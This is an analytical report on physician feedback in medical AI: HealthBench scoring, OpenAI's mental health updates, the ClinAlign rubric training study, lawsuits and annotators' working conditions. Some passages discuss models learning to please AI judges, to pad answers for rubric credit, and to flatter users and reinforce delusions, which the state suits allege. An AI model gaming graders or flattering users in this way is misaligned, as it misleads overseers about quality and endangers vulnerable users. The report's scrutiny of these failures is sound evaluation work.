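OpenAI collects medical feedback on a far larger scale than the infertility study, which relied on two specialists. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers of the kind the company's models give to patients and clinicians. OpenAI has described these physicians, their tasks and the improvement in the answers, but it has disclosed much less about how it used their judgments in training.

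### HealthBench and its scoring rule

OpenAI released HealthBench, its public test of health conversations, in May 2025. It built the test with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The 5,000 conversations come partly from language models and partly from people who tried to make models fail. The physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese test.

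Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something a good answer contains and negative for something it should avoid. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's language models, checks the criteria one at a time and decides whether the answer meets each of them. The score, as Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, describe it, is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

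In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight on the stairs for two days and asks which antacid to buy. The rubric has 20 positive points.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to an emergency department today | +10 | Met | Met | – |
| Explains that heart trouble can feel like indigestion | +5 | – | Met | – |
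| Asks about breathlessness and pain in the arm or jaw | +3 | – | Met | – |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Suggests taking an antacid first and waiting to see if it helps | −8 | – | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 12/20 = 0.60 | −6/20 = −0.30 |

Answer A is short and safe. Answer B is thorough but tells a man with a possible heart attack to wait. It earns the same score as A because its extra explanations offset the dangerous advice. A single answer can score below zero, as C does, but a model's overall score is the average over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1. The average for these three answers is 0.30. A model with a high average can therefore still give dangerous advice. HealthBench also measures worst-case performance by looking at the least helpful answer a model gives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in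 medical benchmark*.

### How well the AI grader matches physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against that of physicians and published their 60,896 verdicts. The 186 physicians judged whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the grader reached a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

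Physicians agreed with each other in 77.5% of cases, which is a modest standard. If each physician marks 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, and kappa is only about 0.36.

Because the verdicts are public, Borgohain and Mariathas could investigate why physicians disagreed. Individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual raters lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing strict or lenient raters would achieve very little. Medical specialty made no clear difference. Physicians usually agreed on plainly good and plainly bad answers and split on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer could reduce some disagreement by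 writing clearer cases, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of it.

OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers to HealthBench conversations. In September 2024 the physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI cautions, as The Decoder notes, that doctors do not normally write chat replies. Long answers also tend to score higher on rubrics, and busy doctors seldom write them.

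HealthBench is a weak test of mental health support in emergencies. Flathers and colleagues at a Boston hospital had three clinicians pick out its conversations related to mental health. They found 610, of which only 19 were mainly about suicide or self-harm. When the team had three AI judges grade 20 models on these conversations, the judges ranked the models almost identically but differed in strictness. The most lenient judge's average score was 0.12 higher than the strictest judge's, so a company that changed judges between two model releases could report a large improvement without any change in the answers.

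### The October 2025 mental health update

OpenAI addressed those emergencies separately on October 3, 2025, when it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's five-step process. OpenAI maps the possible harms, then begins to measure them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health and safety experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trains the model further and changes the product, measures the results, and repeats the process where needed.

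The central documents are written guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the desired and undesired responses. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In response to such an attachment, the model should encourage contact with other people. If a user has delusions, the model should show empathy without confirming the false belief. In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, explains that no aircraft can do this, suggests a calming exercise and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust.

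OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians from its Global Physician Network, which then had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. They included psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analyzing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and advising on the general approach.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways, which have different baselines and cannot be combined.

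| Area | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: share of answers that comply, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | Live traffic: estimated fall in answers that do not fully comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

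OpenAI's headline figure of 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses comes from the live-traffic estimates. The clinicians' ratings show a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. That figure includes any progress the first version of GPT-5 had already made, so the update's own effect on clinicians' ratings could be larger or smaller. How often the new model still gives undesired answers depends on GPT-4o's rate. If GPT-4o gave them in half of these difficult conversations, the new model would give them in about 31%, and if GPT-4o gave them in 10%, the new model would give them in about 6%.

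The gains were largest in the automated tests, where the share of failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. Clinicians' ratings improved most for suicide and self-harm, the area with the smallest gain in the automated tests. Different baselines may explain this, since OpenAI had worked on suicide and self-harm before and the August version of GPT-5 already did fairly well there.

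The way OpenAI chose its test cases also exaggerates the gains. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If an old and a new model each failed in 10% of difficult conversations, but in mostly different ones, a test made only of the old model's failures would give the old model 0% and the new one about 90%, even though they are equally good. OpenAI's tests are probably less extreme, and the company warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Language models also graded the answers, so it is unclear how much of the jump from 27% to 92% clinicians would have seen.

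Measuring live traffic avoids the problem of selected cases, but the relevant messages are so rare that they are hard to detect accurately. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all other messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would be genuine. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates of how common such messages are may change materially. Even small shares involve many people. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated the previous October, that would be about 1.35 million people.

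After the update, accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI did not attribute these changes to the mental health training.

### What 71 to 77% agreement leaves open

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, and calls this "fair inter-rater reliability". Its account omits the share of responses that clinicians called undesirable, which is needed to correct for chance agreement. If they rejected half the responses, the range corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42 to 0.54. If they rejected a fifth, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28, and at the lower end the clinicians would agree barely more often than expected by chance.

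An overall agreement figure doesn't show which responses psychiatrists disagreed about. Disagreement over a reply's length poses little danger, but it is more serious if they disagree over whether the reply should have mentioned a crisis line, because the model then has no clear standard to learn when the stakes are highest. OpenAI could show where the disagreements lie by publishing the table of verdicts for each area.

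Random rating errors usually make two models look more alike than they are, so disagreement among clinicians does not necessarily mean the reported improvement is too large. For example, if each clinician gave the wrong verdict 15% of the time, two clinicians would agree on about 74% of responses. If undesired responses really fell from 40% to 10%, these clinicians would reject 43% of the old model's responses and 22% of the new one's, so a true fall of 75% would look like 49%. This assumes that every response has a correct verdict and that the errors are independent.

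### The 2026 updates

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company extended the work in May 2026 to risks that emerge gradually. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations that contained signs of serious danger, so that ChatGPT can recognize a later request as risky. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long to use it. OpenAI reports that safe-response performance improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, but again gives no starting rate. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An incorrect note about a user's past could affect how ChatGPT responds to an innocent question.

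The June 2026 account covers general health questions, which more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT every week. The network then had more than 260 physicians, so the 700,000 reviews average about 2,700 per physician. Physicians assess whether answers are accurate, clear, complete, useful and suitably cautious, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics and other grading criteria.

OpenAI again compared its models with physicians. The physicians wrote answers to representative conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 answers from the physicians and the models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to all free users, above the physicians and the older models on every criterion, including accuracy and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs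 or failed to ask for needed information.

Using separate physicians to write and judge the answers is a strength of this comparison. However, OpenAI's account does not mention whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, or whether the scores were adjusted for length. Even without labels, physicians could probably recognize many chatbot answers by their style. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study that tests AI on many health tasks, used a newer OpenAI test called HealthBench Professional. That test has 525 conversations with clinicians, and its standard score corrects for the length of the answer. The comparison in the June account measures the quality of written answers to fixed questions, so it can't show whether patients who follow the advice do better.

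OpenAI also reports that automated monitors checking live traffic found a 71% fall in two months in the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem. As with the clinicians' ratings in October, this figure is relative, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The monitors also count flags rather than confirmed medical errors. If a monitor misses errors in confident, well-organized text, a model that writes more of such text will get fewer flags without becoming more accurate. Physicians could check a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers from before and after the change to estimate how much of the fall reflects fewer errors.

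Results also depend heavily on which conversations a company tests. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget. Daily work includes many routine requests, whereas OpenAI chose the October conversations because models tended to fail on them. Neither figure predicts how often an ordinary patient will receive bad advice.

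OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets US users connect their medical records. In September, the company released an open test that it had developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the test as covering everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare software on behalf of staff.

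### From the physician's verdict to the model

OpenAI does not say in its October or June accounts whether it uses physicians' grades as a training reward. It could train the model on the clinicians' work in at least three ways. It could use the ideal responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It could turn the ratings of different models' answers into preference pairs, for a reward model or for direct preference optimization (DPO). It could also use an AI judge to apply the rubrics and written guides to new answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI confirms only that the guides help it teach the model and that physicians' feedback becomes criteria for measuring answers.

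How much the test results prove depends on whether the company trained the model on clinicians' ratings or on an AI judge's scores. If it used the ratings, the clinicians' disagreements became errors in the training data. If it used an AI judge and a similar judge graded the tests, the model may have learned to produce answers that such judges score highly, and clinicians' opinions would not reflect part of the gain from 27% to 92%. Even with different judges, the same guides define both the aim of the training and success in the automated tests, so a mistake in a guide would raise the score and make the answers worse.

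It is also unclear who checks the raters. Outsiders can examine the HealthBench verdicts, as Borgohain and Mariathas did, but OpenAI's October account includes no comparable data for the 1,814 mental health ratings. There is also no mention of an outside audit, the instructions to raters or a rule for resolving disagreements. The same network supplied the clinicians who wrote ideal responses and the reviewers, and nothing in the account rules out one clinician doing both. A psychiatrist who helped write the desired reply to a delusional user will probably approve of a model that gives it. The separate panel in June avoided part of this problem, but the network had also helped define what counts as a good answer.

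Independent testing suggests that models' responses to users in crisis are improving. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between such users and 77 versions of models from several companies. More than 30 clinical experts from outside organizations, including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the 14 behaviors Transluce measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The newest models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide directly, but some would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

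Transluce tested the models with simulated users and automated judges, so it did not measure effects on patients. OpenAI gave Transluce anonymized information about real conversations and special access to its systems. Transluce published the transcripts, the judgments and a template of its agreement with the companies, which makes its work easier to check than OpenAI's own. But its results cannot show whether physicians' feedback caused the improvement, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

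### Legal responsibility for a general chatbot's advice

Malpractice law applies to professionals such as doctors, who need a license and owe each patient a duty of care. People harmed by a chatbot's advice usually have to rely instead on general rules about defective products, negligence and deceptive marketing. Whether the FDA regulates a product depends mainly on its intended use. A company that offers a general assistant and does not promote it for diagnosis or treatment can argue that it is not selling a medical device. That argument weakens as the company adds and promotes features that interpret a user's medical records. Privacy law has a similar gap, because HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors but generally not consumer apps that patients send their own records to.

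US states have begun to use consumer protection law instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, particularly to parents. Among other harms, the states allege that the products gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the October suits rest on state consumer protection laws, and Bernard and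 Hendrix add that some also bring claims under state privacy law.

Part of the states' case is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to build trust, and that it then reinforced users' delusions. Preference training can produce this behavior because raters tend to favor answers that agree with them, so a model trained on ordinary users' preferences can learn to flatter them. Clinicians' feedback could correct this if it outweighs the feedback that rewards agreement. OpenAI did not explain in its October and June accounts how it balances the two.

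For a consumer protection claim, a court would look closely at whether OpenAI's safety statements were misleading. OpenAI can cite its work with clinicians and the improvement in its published test results as evidence of care. The states can point out that ChatGPT's August 2025 default model gave compliant answers in only 27% of the difficult mental health tests, although OpenAI would reply that it chose them for their difficulty.

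OpenAI rejects the accusation that it neglects safety. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company called its age-specific protections "industry-leading". It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, promised to develop more safeguards with experts, and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards and parental controls.

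The states' allegations are unproven, as are those in the private suits over mental health harms, many of which a California court is handling together. In its February update, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant facts. Plaintiffs can ask a court to order OpenAI to release internal documents, which might include its instructions to raters and records of how it used their ratings in training, though courts often keep such material confidential.

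## Turning physicians' preferences into rubrics and principles

OpenAI turns physicians' comments into grading criteria, but it has published little about how. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process step by step, including the instructions given to language models and the number of hours physicians were paid for. Most of the team works at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. Physicians compared pairs of answers, a commercial model turned each verdict into a rubric, and physicians corrected the rubrics. The team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, which a model used to write rubrics for new questions. They trained two open models on the rubrics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

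### Where physicians and the public disagree

The team started with 103,575 questions from public collections, each with two answers and a label showing which one a person had preferred. Many came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The team then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 questions that required medical knowledge.

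Three physicians then independently chose the better answer in each pair. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, with a reported kappa of 0.47. Their choices matched the public labels only 60 to 64% of the time.

The comparison is clearer when all the figures are percentages. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees, so on average two physicians agreed on

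$$0.552 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.448 \approx 70\%$$

of the pairs. A physician therefore agreed with another physician only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than with the public label. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.40 between two physicians and 0.20 to 0.28 between a physician and the public. The reported 0.47 is too high for a choice between two answers at this level of agreement, so the physicians may also have had the option of declaring a tie.

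As a rough estimate, if every pair has one medically better answer and all raters make independent mistakes, agreement of 70% implies a single physician picks the better answer about 82% of the time. The public label would be right 66 to 72% of the time, and the majority of three physicians about 91%. Training on public votes would push a medical model toward the worse answer in roughly three pairs out of ten, compared with one in eleven for the physicians' majority. The majority's real error rate is probably higher, because some pairs are much harder to judge than others.

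Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, but they don't analyze which kinds of answers the public favored, and careless voting would produce the same figures. The cause matters because random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, whereas a shared preference for reassurance would push the model toward reassuring answers.

A developer should therefore not treat public votes on medical answers as medical judgments. The votes may still be useful, since the person who asked a question knows best whether the answer was understandable and addressed their concern. A project could ask users about clarity and physicians about accuracy and safety.

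### From a verdict to a rubric

For each pair, GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority verdict, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician flagged mistakes, clarified vague criteria and pointed out missing ones. A second physician checked the changes and the updated rubric. The rubric went through another round unless both physicians accepted it.

Physicians accepted 5,297 rubrics (75.3%) in the first round, 1,083 in the second and the remaining 654 in the third. Acceptance took an average of 1.34 rounds.

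A rubric gives reasons that a reviewer can examine, which a choice between two answers does not. But converting preferences into rubrics also loses information. In about 3,150 pairs, one of the three physicians disagreed with the other two, and GPT-5.1 received only the majority's choice.

The instructions also called for criteria in a "positive, additive form", so answers never lose points, whereas HealthBench can deduct them. An answer that told a man with chest tightness to wait would only miss the credit for a criterion such as "avoids suggesting that he wait".

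### Condensing the rubrics into principles

The team wanted to write rubrics for many more questions without paying physicians to review each one. With physicians' help, they sorted medical questions along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Categories | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Not urgent; possibly urgent; emergency | 13 |
| Uncertainty | Enough information; gaps that questions can fill; gaps that need an examination or test | 8 |
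| User's expertise | Layperson; professional | 10 |
| Task | 21 types, from medication safety to insurance paperwork | 88 |

GPT-5.1 assigned each approved rubric to the categories it reflected. Within each category, software grouped about 60 criteria at a time by similar meaning, and GPT-5.1 summarized each group in one sentence. The team repeated this up to three times, until there were few enough summaries for physicians to edit into final principles. Physicians also corrected the categories, adding a task type for advice before and after medical procedures, which patients often ask about but which the model's groupings had underrepresented.

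The 7,034 rubrics contain between about 49,000 and 141,000 criteria, or at least 400 criteria per principle. Condensing them into principles preserves common requirements, such as explaining when to seek emergency care, but probably loses a warning about one dangerous drug combination that appears in only three rubrics. The principles can prompt a model to consider drug interactions, but the model must already have learned which ones matter.

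### One question through the scheme

Lyu and colleagues used the principles to create rubrics for 16,872 more medical questions. GPT-5.1 classified each question, a program retrieved the matching principles (22.9 on average), and GPT-5.1 converted them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. The article does not describe physicians reviewing these new rubrics.

Suppose a patient writes that they started a blood pressure tablet last week, feel dizzy when they stand up and wonder whether to stop taking it. The categories and guidance in the table follow the article, but the classification and criteria are invented for this example.

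| Category | Guidance for that category | Criterion for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly urgent | Stay calm, give steps in order and explain when to seek care | Tells the patient to get emergency care if they faint or have chest pain |
| Gaps that questions can fill | Ask for the missing details | Asks for the drug's name, the dose and a recent blood pressure reading |
| Layperson | Use plain language and make the advice easy to act on | Explains in everyday words why the tablet can cause dizziness |
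| Main task: medication safety | Consider other drugs and illnesses; do not prescribe doses or substitutes | Advises speaking to the prescriber or a pharmacist before stopping the tablet |
| Second task: self-care and monitoring | Give practical steps and thresholds for getting help | Suggests standing up slowly and checking blood pressure at home |

During training, the model writes eight answers to the question, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B checks each one against the criteria. The drafting instructions do not call for points, but if every criterion counts equally, an answer that meets all five scores 1.0. An answer that omits only the advice about standing up slowly scores 0.8, and so does one that tells the patient to stop the tablet immediately but gets everything else right. GRPO would reinforce these two answers equally, even though suddenly stopping some blood pressure drugs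 is dangerous. Giving more points to safety criteria, or failing any answer that breaks one, would fix this.

### What the training changed

Before using GRPO, the team tested whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would be enough. They split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question using the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reproduce these answers. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the test questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. It had apparently learned what to include for particular questions and could not apply this to new ones.

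This pilot is weak evidence that GRPO is the better method, because the team did not run GRPO on the same 3,000 questions. The team also tested only one model and one way of writing the examples.

The team then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on several sets of rubrics. HealthBench Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench. The reasoning and safety scores come from LLMEval-Med, a test based on patient records and expert-written cases, and the creative writing score comes from a general chatbot test.

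| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench Hard | All of HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| From principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |

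Rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 and revised by physicians raised the HealthBench Hard score from 5.2% to 22.9%, but the unedited drafts alone raised it to 21.2%, so the edits account for only 1.7 of the 17.7 points. The edits added 4.1 points on the full HealthBench and 6.9 points on medical reasoning, while the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the drafts. The results table gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

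Physicians still influenced the drafts, because GPT-5.1 wrote them after seeing which answer the physicians preferred. The team could have measured how much the 21,102 physician labels contributed by training a second model on drafts based on the public labels and a third on drafts written without any labels. It did not run these comparisons, so the physician labels' contribution is unknown.

The rise in the creative writing score from 13.2 to 50.5 is surprising, since medical rubrics have nothing to do with fiction. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as following the user's intent and organizing its advice. It may also have learned to write longer, fuller answers, which AI judges tend to favor. Either way, some of the improvement on the medical tests probably reflects clearer or fuller presentation rather than improved medical content.

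That fits the limitation Lyu and colleagues emphasize, that the method did not substantially improve multi-step reasoning. They suggest combining it with training that targets reasoning directly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that did something similar, using verifiable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination outperformed either kind of reward alone.

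In another experiment, the team held computing power constant and varied the number of different questions from 1,000 to 20,000. More questions always helped, although most of the gain came from the first 5,000. A hospital with a fixed training budget would therefore do better to cover more kinds of questions than to repeat a small set. But this result is hard to reconcile with the main experiments, in which performance usually stopped improving within 20 training steps. If the batch size of 64 refers to questions, the model would have trained on only 1,280 by then, less than a fifth of those the physicians had labelled.

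The principles can also help a model without such training. The model looks up the principles for a question, writes its own rubric, and revises its draft to meet that rubric. This improved HealthBench Hard scores for the models tested, but the gains leveled off after a few revisions.

### How the scores compare with current models

The larger model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Training on the full set of principle-based rubrics raised its HealthBench Hard score from 15.0% to 33.4%. Lyu and colleagues highlight that this beats the 31.6% scored by OpenAI's o3, a figure that also appears in a chart from OpenAI. But o3 dates from April 2025, and Baichuan-M2, another medical model in the article's results table, scored 34.7%.

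Newer scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | Adjusted for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| ClinAlign, 30 billion parameters | 33.4 | Not reported |
| Baichuan-M2, 32 billion parameters | 34.7 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 36.6 |

A small open model's unadjusted score is close to GPT-6 Astra's, but this doesn't show that it has almost caught up, partly because longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. OpenAI now subtracts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and raises the scores of shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 1,697 characters, so its score went up. A model whose answers averaged 4,000 characters would lose nearly 16 points, almost as many as the 30-billion-parameter model gained from training. Lyu and colleagues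 do not report the length of their models' answers, so it is unclear how the models would score after the adjustment.

OpenAI also believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, beyond which higher scores mean little. The company recommends HealthBench Professional, where the length-adjusted score rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 64.7 for Astra. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.5 scored 31.5 and Astra scored 36.6. Lyu and colleagues did not test their models on HealthBench Professional.

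### Rubrics written from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with less direct help from physicians. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions from existing reference answers, and a smaller OpenAI model graded the trained model's output. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, much like a HealthBench score, with weights from 0.3 for optional content to 1.0 for essentials. A second version, in which the grader gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric, worked slightly better. In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, the second version scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics a model wrote from reference answers. When the rubrics were written without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. SFT on expert answers reached only 20.4%. Because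 all these methods were compared on the same test, the results support ClinAlign's choice of GRPO over SFT better than ClinAlign's own pilot does.

Both studies suggest that a language model can do much of the rubric writing if experts first supply a reference answer or a verdict. But average scores can hide the value of physicians' edits, since correcting one dangerous criterion about insulin might change only a few answers in a thousand.

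### Less than a minute per judgment

ClinAlign's physicians cost far less than the $500,000 Lambert estimates for a smaller preference data contract. Lyu and colleagues report that 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example.

Each example needed three labels and, with an average of 1.34 rounds, about 2.7 reviews, so the physicians had about 57 seconds for each task. Labeling a pair means reading a question and two answers. If each answer has 300 words, reading both at an ordinary pace takes more than two minutes. Even if a label took only 30 seconds, physicians would have had about a minute and a half for each review to check up to 20 criteria for errors and think about what was missing.

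Unless the reported hours leave out some of the work, many physicians must have skimmed. Starting from a fluent draft makes skimming more likely, because it is easier to accept a plausible criterion than to notice that an important one is missing. The 75.3% acceptance rate in the first round could mean that GPT-5.1's drafts were good or that the reviews were superficial. A developer could find out by planting known errors in some drafts, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning sign, and counting how many the physicians catch. Recording the time spent on each review and the changes made to each draft would also give a regulator much better evidence than two approvals.

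Another simple check is to score the two original answers with each finished rubric and see whether the physicians' choice scores higher, but the article reports no such test. It evaluates how well the AI judge applies rubrics only by comparing it with another model. The judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 verdicts on HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4.1 matches physicians only moderately well.

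The main tests of the trained models have a similar weakness. HealthBench's questions differ from the training questions, and physicians wrote its rubrics, so the models could not simply memorize the test. But a language model still grades the answers against a list of criteria, much as in training. High scores show that the models learned to satisfy checklists on new questions, but physicians might still prefer other answers. In the infertility study, specialists more often chose the model with the lower test scores.

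No physician compared the models' answers before and after training. If three physicians had each judged the same 500 pairs, at five minutes per judgment, the work would have taken 125 hours in total and cost $3,000 at ClinAlign's rate of pay.

Outside researchers could do some of these checks if they had the labels and rubrics. Lyu and colleagues promised to release the data once their paper, *ClinAlign* (2026), was accepted, and they published the paper at a conference in July 2026. In August, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, linked to two models but no dataset, although the data may be available elsewhere.

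## Doctors and AI judges as sources of feedback

ClinAlign's reported hours suggest that some of its physicians worked too fast to read everything they approved. In *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai (第一财经), three people with medical training describe how quotas, pay and instructions shaped the judgments they gave. All three used to work on medical AI products in China. The article gives them pseudonyms and doesn't name their employers.

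### A quota of 300 patients a day

Zhong Sheng studied clinical medicine at a three-year college, spent a year at a township clinic, and then labelled hospital records for three years at a medical software company in Hangzhou. Zhong tagged the diagnoses, drugs, operations and outcomes in each record so that a model could learn to suggest treatment plans. Base pay was 10,000 yuan a month, and with bonuses Zhong earned more than 20,000. Zhong still plans to take the exam for a physician's licence.

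The daily target began at 150 patients and rose in steps to 280. By the end, even completing 300 a day did not earn Zhong the full bonus, and his pay had fallen by more than half. A new patient's short record took two or three minutes, so 300 like it would take 10 to 15 hours. The longest histories needed more than 60 tags and could take over 20 minutes.

Because the target was a number of patients, the easiest way to save time was to skim the long histories, which show when a drug stopped working and what the doctor tried next. Zhong says the model hardly seemed to improve in three years and always proposed the guideline treatment. Missing tags from late in the illness could explain that, but so could many other things.

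Agreement statistics would catch only some of this, because agreement falls when two people tagging the same record miss different details, but not when both stop reading at the same point and miss everything after it. Zhong's tags recorded facts rather than preferences, but a doctor comparing drafts under such a quota would have the same reason to pick whichever looked better at a glance.

### An unwritten rule against full marks

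Zhou Yan, who has a master's degree in neurosurgery, earned about 5,000 yuan a month at community clinics before taking a job as an "AI medical reviewer" that paid 13,000. The job required little clinical experience, and Zhou thinks a new medical graduate could have passed the interviews with some preparation. For two months Zhou scored conversations between users and a large internet company's health assistant, mostly about pictures users had uploaded.

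Two reviewers scored each conversation and agreed on a verdict, which a team leader then checked. The company encouraged them to argue. On paper this is stronger than the single physician's label in the Stanford triage study. But reviewers knew the team leader would send work back if they gave full marks too often, so they looked for faults in answers that were already good. Zhou says the scores made the model appear to improve slowly without ever being good enough.

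Preference training depends only on differences between scores, so it would not suffer if reviewers took one point off every answer. But if they lower only the best scores, an excellent answer marked down from 5 to 4 ties with a good one, and training no longer favors it. An invented fault can do more harm, because a reviewer who objects to a harmless warning teaches the model to leave it out.

Two reviewers who follow the same rule will agree more often, so kappa could rise even as the scores get worse. Unless the company keeps the two original scores along with the joint verdict, it also loses any record of initial disagreement.

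### Only common skin diseases

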